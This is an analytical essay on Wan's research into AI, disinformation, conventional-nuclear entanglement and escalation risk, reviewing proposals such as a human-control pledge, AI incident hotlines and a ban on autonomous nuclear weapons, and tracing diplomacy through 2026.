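False reports of attacks can also mislead leaders. In April 2025, gunmen killed civilians near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and in May India struck what it called terrorist bases in Pakistan. During the fighting that followed, mainstream media in both countries broadcast AI-generated content that supported false stories of captured territory and successful strikes on strategic targets. India's chief of defense staff said the armed forces spent about 15% of their time countering fake news.

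Wan believes this disinformation could easily have led to a longer war and possibly a direct nuclear confrontation. He gives no example of a false report that changed a military order, and the Indian statement suggests that the armed forces were catching many of them. It also suggests that officers had to spend time checking rumors during a fast-moving conflict that included the missile strike near Rawalpindi. A false report that a missile had hit a nuclear base would be particularly dangerous if it arrived while real missiles were landing.

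A 2016 case in the 2021 cyber study is stronger evidence that false reports can reach people in power. A fake news story claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear retaliation over Syria. Pakistan's defense minister believed it and made a nuclear threat against Israel on Twitter. Israel's defense ministry replied that the quotation was invented, and the exchange ended. Israel and Pakistan were not fighting each other and had time to correct the mistake. In May 2025, India and Pakistan would have had less time to do so and less reason to believe each other's denials.

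### Precision-strike and hypersonic weapons

Wan discusses advanced precision-strike weapons in both of his 2026 texts and says they are "bridging the conventional-nuclear divide." An accurate conventional missile can destroy a silo, bomber or command post that once would have taken a nuclear warhead to destroy. A state can therefore threaten another's second-strike force without using nuclear weapons, and the threatened state may have to decide whether to use its own nuclear weapons before it loses them.

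Neither text mentions hypersonic weapons, and Wan says little about them elsewhere. His clearest passage, in the 2019 framework, is about hypersonic glide vehicles, which separate from a rocket and maneuver toward the target. Citing earlier UN research, Wan notes that a defender may not know until the last moment whether the vehicle is heading for conventional or nuclear forces, or which kind of warhead it carries. The 2021 cyber study adds that hacking could help glide vehicles and other conventional weapons carry out missions that once required nuclear ones. Wan does not claim that speed alone makes these weapons destabilizing.

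Defensive systems can cause the same fear. In his 2021 study of escalation strategies, Wan writes that the United States presents its missile defenses as protection against regional threats and states such as North Korea, but Russia and China see them as a threat to their ability to retaliate. In their worst case, an American first strike destroys most of their missiles and the defenses intercept the few that remain. They may therefore see a new interceptor meant to reassure an American ally as preparation for such a strike.

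### Wider doctrines and confidence in control

Nuclear doctrines affect how a state responds once it has guessed its attacker's intent. Russia's 2024 revision, read literally, could cover an attack by Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons but receives arms from the United States, Britain and France. North Korea's 2022 law on pre-emptive use extends to a non-nuclear state acting "in collusion" with a nuclear-armed one. A state without nuclear weapons can therefore increase the risk of nuclear use against it by partnering with a nuclear-armed state.

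Some other states word their nuclear policies vaguely and do so deliberately. The United States says its nuclear forces help deter "all forms of strategic attack," Pakistan speaks of countering a full spectrum of threats, and France says it will protect its vital interests against aggression in any form. Wan argues that such policies cover more kinds of attack as states invent new ways to target satellites or power grids, even if the wording stays the same.

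China's stated policy is narrower. Its no-first-use promise rules out a nuclear reply to a cyberattack, as Wan and colleagues point out, though American doubts about the promise weaken that reassurance. Such doubts may make a rival more careful, but they can also make it think the other side is about to fire. An analysis in Lawfare warns that worst-case estimates of an adversary's willingness to use nuclear weapons may look prudent but can themselves drive escalation.

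Governments can also make the opposite mistake and trust too much in their ability to control a conflict. Wan borrows the phrase "false sense of supremacy" for the belief that advanced technology will give them this control. He expects the belief to encourage more aggressive behavior and discourage governments from updating their crisis plans. He also cites research that describes American policy in Ukraine as "learning by doing," in which Washington responded to Russian nuclear threats by trial and error. Gradual steps are safer than one large one, but a government that takes another step whenever nothing happens may not find the nuclear threshold until it has crossed it. Each nuclear threat that Russia does not carry out also makes the next one easier to dismiss, which adds to the temptation to keep going.

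### Whether the thresholds are holding

None of these incidents led to nuclear use. The Carnegie Endowment concludes from Spider Web that Moscow will not answer such attacks with nuclear weapons in a local conventional war. It sees Russia's doctrine as still aimed at the United States and at preventing a global war, even if the wording might allow nuclear use in Ukraine.

Russia's response fits that view. It moved its bombers to protect them, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Strikes Put Russia's Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run*. 15min's *Rusija pirmą kartą į Tolimuosius Rytus perkėlė visus strateginius bombonešius*, a Lithuanian report, counted 47 at a single base in the Far East. Ukraine has continued to attack dual-capable aircraft. In November 2026 it said it had hit five more warplanes at the Savasleyka airfield, including three that carry Kinzhal hypersonic missiles, according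 to International Business Times' *Ukraine Says It Hit Five Russian Warplanes Deep Inside Russia*. If hitting a bomber were enough on its own to trigger a Russian nuclear response, one would have happened by now.

Wan sees the same events as warnings. Spider Web left most of Russia's second-strike force intact, and the attacker had no nuclear weapons. Only one side had nuclear weapons in the Viasat attack, too. India and Pakistan both have them, but their conflict was short. The case Wan considers most dangerous, in which one nuclear power damages another's command or warning systems during a war, has not yet occurred. The Carnegie Endowment's conclusion covers only local wars, so it and Wan's view could both be right.

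There have also been too few incidents to settle whether thresholds are robust. If ten serious incidents each had an independent 5% chance of leading to nuclear use, there would still be about a 60% chance that none of them did. A run of safe outcomes would therefore be unsurprising even if thresholds were fairly fragile.

Evidence about what leaders considered would be more useful than another attack that passed without nuclear escalation. If Russian records showed that officials quickly ruled out Western involvement and never discussed nuclear options after Spider Web, they would support the robust reading. Evidence of raised alert levels, orders to prepare nuclear weapons or a belief that Washington had directed the attack would support Wan's reading. Such evidence may take decades to appear, as it did for the Soviet submarine in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Until then, changes in posture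 offer a partial test. Moving bombers out of range suggests that a state expects to withstand further attacks, while a shift toward launch on warning would suggest that it no longer trusts its forces to survive them.

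## Wan's proposals for risk reduction and dialogue

The one promise governments widely share about AI and nuclear weapons is that people will stay in control of nuclear use. Wan and his co-authors want more states to make this promise but expect it to offer little protection until governments say what it covers. Their other proposals address matters the promise leaves out, including failures of military software and rules for conduct in space and cyberspace.

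### The human-control pledge

In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) trace the pledge to a 2022 conference reviewing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. In a working paper for the conference, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

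In February 2023, the United States put the same wording into a draft declaration on military AI that it wanted other states to join. The wording was gone by the international launch that November, after American consultations with allies had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion." Su and colleagues add in their October 2025 report that officials from states without nuclear weapons had questioned the principle in closed meetings. These officials said it might legitimize human decisions to use nuclear weapons, since a rule about who makes the decision implies that somebody may make it. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers it extremely doubtful that any nuclear use could comply with humanitarian law. A government that agrees has reason to avoid such a rule, even if it also fears automated launch.

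The wording appeared again in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document from a summit in Seoul on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 100 countries attended, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, and about 60 endorsed the text, including four nuclear-armed states: France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. China attended but did not endorse it. But two months later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls this the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI.

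The Biden–Xi statement is narrower than the 2022 wording. The earlier text covers actions that inform a decision, so it could apply to software that assesses a missile warning. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision, so a government could fully automate its warning system and still honor their statement.

No state has fully explained which actions must be left to humans. In UN talks on conventional autonomous weapons, governments have at least listed what an operator should be able to do, such as limit the targets, area and duration of an attack, change the mission, or shut the system down. They still disagree about the principle. Russia rejects the idea of "meaningful" control, while the United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment." For nuclear weapons, American policy in 2022 set a stricter standard by requiring a human "in the loop." The commander of Russia's missile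 forces has said only that replacing a human in the decision is "currently impractical," which does not rule out doing so later.

Su and colleagues conclude that the pledge needs working definitions, clear accountability and technical benchmarks. For example, a military could give officers a false AI recommendation during an exercise and record how many rejected it. This would test whether automation bias had left the officers with only nominal control.

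### Proposals specific to AI

The most ambitious proposal in the October 2025 report is an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. Experts think no state operates one yet, though Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, an autonomous underwater drone with a nuclear warhead. According to the report, the ban might have to cover all dual-capable platforms. Otherwise a state could build an autonomous bomber, classify it as conventional and arm it with nuclear weapons later.

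Covering those platforms closes a loophole but makes the ban harder to accept, because militaries also want autonomous aircraft for conventional war. Negotiators would also have to define autonomy. A ballistic missile already flies without human supervision after launch, so the ban would need to focus on who chooses the target and orders the launch.

Hotlines for AI incidents would require less of governments. Washington and Moscow have had a direct line since 1963 and agreed on another for cyber incidents in 2013. A similar line for AI would let a government explain a drone malfunction before its neighbor treated the drone as an attacker. The authors think this could be particularly useful for India and Pakistan. But a government planning an attack could also use the line to falsely claim a malfunction. Explanations would be more credible if both sides agreed beforehand what evidence to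 send, such as the drone's position and the time its operators lost contact.

The report also suggests that nuclear-armed states publish national declarations on how they intend to use AI in their nuclear forces, perhaps with UN Security Council endorsement. A government could lie in its declaration, but others could question it about specific commitments.

Most safety standards would be domestic, because the systems are so secret. States could set rules for a weapon's whole life, as they do for cybersecurity, and place stricter duties on riskier uses, as the European Union's AI Act does for civilian systems. The authors also suggest a shutdown mechanism like the one AI companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A nuclear version would need a dependable backup. Switching off a faulty warning system during a crisis could prevent a false alarm, but it could also leave leaders unable to see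 whether an attack was coming.

### The five steps of January 2026

Writing alone in January 2026, Wan extends the agenda from AI to all multidomain operations. He proposes five steps:

1. **Clarify strategic stability.** Nuclear-armed states should explain what they think threatens it. Wan objects that they too often call the risks unpredictable or uncontrollable, which lets them avoid examining their own doctrines and investments.
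2. **Map escalation scenarios.** States with and without nuclear weapons should discuss which systems they value most and which actions they would find especially escalatory. Allies and other like-minded states could begin with wargames and joint exercises.
3. **Update crisis agreements.** States should revise existing rules and procedures to cover cyber operations, space and new weapons.
4. **Use regional forums.** States already share contacts for cyber incidents and hold workshops and exercises on maritime security in places such as the Baltic and the South China Sea. Wan wants them to consider how incidents in different domains could combine.
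5. **Track technology in global governance.** Governments should involve companies more regularly and assess new technology systematically. Wan points to SpaceX, which has directly affected military operations in Ukraine, and to the scientific advisers who serve the chemical weapons treaty. He thinks the NPT lags behind in this respect.

These steps are meant to help governments interpret each other's actions correctly, though none would by itself remove a weapon or lower an alert level. Scenario mapping would probably help most, but it also requires the most candor. A government that identifies the satellite it most fears losing also shows its adversary what to attack. Wan allows for this by asking for exchanges only "to the extent possible."

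### Agreements on military conduct

Wan uses incidents-at-sea agreements as a model for updating crisis agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first one in 1972. It requires warships to avoid collisions and signal their maneuvers, forbids them to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships, and provides for annual reviews. It does not limit the size or weapons of either navy. Because captains know what to expect, a ship that follows the rules is less alarming, and a violation gives early warning. Each side can also observe the other's compliance without inspectors.

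Such agreements can cover new technology. In 2021, only months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Norway and Russia updated theirs to include remotely operated deep-sea vehicles and a larger area. The update shows that Russia and a NATO member could still agree on practical rules at that point, but not that the new rules have prevented an escalation. Other states have specified safe distances or added rules on lasers.

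Wan wants states to revisit similar arrangements, including a 1989 US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities and the 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which China and the United States both accept. The 1989 agreement restricts interference with command and control networks when it could injure people or damage equipment. An update could extend this restriction to interference that corrupts warning data without causing physical harm.

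Another of Wan's proposals is to put NC3 off limits to cyber operations. In a 2021 commentary for the European Leadership Network, he suggested starting with political declarations as a foundation for later formal agreements. The United States and Russia held initial discussions on the idea that year. Wan also proposed sharing information about cyber exercises.

This rule would be harder to enforce than a safe distance between ships, because intruders try to stay hidden. States would also have to say which networks are nuclear, which could help an attacker. If a network serves both nuclear and conventional forces, the rule would also protect the conventional forces, and military planners may refuse to give up such a target. A pledge could also make a discovered intrusion more frightening, since the victim might wonder why its adversary had broken a rule it usually kept. The rule would be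 most useful if it made commanders seek political approval before approaching these networks.

### What the measures could have done about Spider Web

Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian bombers is a difficult test for these proposals, because Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and was not a party to the US–Russian agreements.

| Measure | Could it have reduced the danger? |
|---|---|
| US–Russian hotline | Yes, if Moscow believed an American assurance that Ukraine had acted without telling Washington |
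| Scenario mapping | Partly; Russia could have explained earlier how it would view a conventional attack on dual-capable bombers |
| Updated 1989 US–Russian agreement | Very little; it would not bind Ukraine |
| Cyber restraint toward NC3 | No; the drones struck aircraft |
| Ban on autonomous nuclear weapons | No; the drones were conventional |
| Rule against drone attacks on nuclear infrastructure | Yes, if Ukraine accepted it and it covered dual-capable aircraft |

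Su and colleagues call for steps to ensure that states do not use drones against nuclear infrastructure. If this infrastructure included bombers, Ukraine would have to spare aircraft that fire cruise missiles at its cities, while Russia could continue using them. A more balanced rule would also require Russia to keep its nuclear-capable bombers out of conventional raids. Russia would be unlikely to agree to this during the war because it would lose part of its air campaign.

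Wan proposes including states without nuclear weapons in the discussions to address the problem of third parties. Ukraine might have learned more about Russian thresholds that way, but it could still have decided that the attack was worth the risk. If Ukraine had told Washington in advance, American officials could have advised against the attack or prepared a message to Moscow, but they could no longer have truthfully denied knowing about it beforehand.

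### Obstacles and replies

These proposals depend on states that often see more benefit in military advantage than in restraint. All nine nuclear-armed states continued to modernize their arsenals in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Wan and his co-authors therefore start with measures against misunderstanding, which do not require states to change their weapons or strategies. This makes agreement more likely but limits what the measures can achieve. For example, they would do little about a state that deliberately uses AI to hunt an adversary's missile submarines.

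To deal with mistrust, they suggest informal talks among experts and officials, and cooperation among like-minded states before wider negotiations. Allies can develop useful procedures this way, but the most dangerous misunderstandings are between rivals. Russia or China may also see a text that allies have already agreed on as a Western demand.

Verification is harder still, because adding AI may not change how a weapon looks, and inspectors would need access to nuclear systems that no state is likely to grant. Su and colleagues therefore proposed in March 2025 that like-minded states start by developing common testing methods, and later exchange test results and make formal commitments. A ban on autonomous nuclear weapons would still depend largely on trust, but it has an advantage over many other bans because leaders have their own reasons to avoid a weapon that could start a nuclear war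 without their approval.

Wan sees China's competition with the United States as an obstacle to a framework like the one Washington built with Moscow, and cites a September 2025 article by Wu in Lawfare, *Why isn't China interested in nuclear risk reduction?* He proposes building instead on rules of conduct that China already accepts. There are signs of Chinese interest in particular risks. Jiang writes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2026) that Chinese strategists remain concerned about entanglement across domains. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has proposed extending the US–Chinese consensus on human control to other nuclear powers, according to the newsletter aisafetychina.

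Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, also sees more room for agreement on AI and nuclear weapons than on many other nuclear issues. In a November 2026 paper, it argues that people often overstate how hard it is to regulate such fast-moving technology, because militaries take years to adopt it. This argument is more convincing for new aircraft than for software, which a military can update without replacing the weapon.

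Some governments object to risk reduction itself. Opatowski (2026), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction: An Illustrative Compendium*, collected official proposals from 2015 to 2024 and found that some states, including Egypt, Iran and South Africa, feared risk reduction would distract from disarmament or replace it. Proposals for hotlines and data exchanges came mainly from the five recognized nuclear powers and some other states, while states without nuclear weapons more often asked for lower alert levels. Many of Wan's recent proposals are closer to what the nuclear powers already favor. He hopes they will help revive disarmament, but he says little in his January paper about how they would do so.

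The choice of forum affects who can take part. The NPT excludes India, Pakistan and Israel, and talks among its five recognized nuclear powers also leave out North Korea. REAIM is open to many more states, but its commitments are not binding. Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, another possible forum, is an informal initiative that includes nuclear-armed states from inside and outside the NPT. In March 2025, Su and colleagues thought a new forum dedicated to AI and nuclear weapons could be valuable, but by October they considered one unrealistic because relations between countries were so poor and their technology so uneven. They preferred to develop ideas in existing forums and bilateral talks.

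### The diplomatic record in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. Russia offered a political commitment to keep observing the treaty's limits, but in *Expiration of New START*, Lavikainen (2026) advised treating the offer with suspicion. In *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits*, Gottemoeller (2026) recounts that President Donald Trump said he wanted a better treaty. Since then, his administration has failed to engage constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. Wan's proposals could reduce misunderstandings between Washington and Moscow, but they would not replace the treaty's limits.

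Wan described the 2026 NPT Review Conference as a pivotal opportunity to begin work on multidomain risk. During the conference, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) mentioned reports of an emerging consensus there on human control. The conference ended in May without consensus on an outcome document, even after its chair had cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles. The NPT is a poor place to secure an agreement on human control if a dispute about something else can block the whole document. Support for pledges elsewhere has also been unsteady. The United States and China declined to join a 2026 declaration on responsible military AI, as Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports.

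After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), set November for the next exchange. The White House called the subject "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, stress that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, so the channel rests on the two governments' announcements.

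The channel resembles the hotline that Wan and his co-authors proposed, but the sentences announcing it do not mention nuclear weapons or define an incident. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that officials had discussed before the summit notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Such incidents could include a military malfunction, or they could be mainly cyberattacks and misuse of commercial models.

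In SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026), two of Wan's co-authors, Lora Saalman and Fei Su, note that trade officials and company executives had a larger role in the talks than at the Biden–Xi summits, where diplomats dominated. Companies would be useful contacts if a commercial model caused an incident, but if a military drone malfunctioned near a nuclear base, a China–USA channel would need to reach the armed forces within minutes. The channel also does not include Russia, which together with the United States holds nearly all of the roughly 2,100–2,200 warheads that SIPRI counts on high alert.
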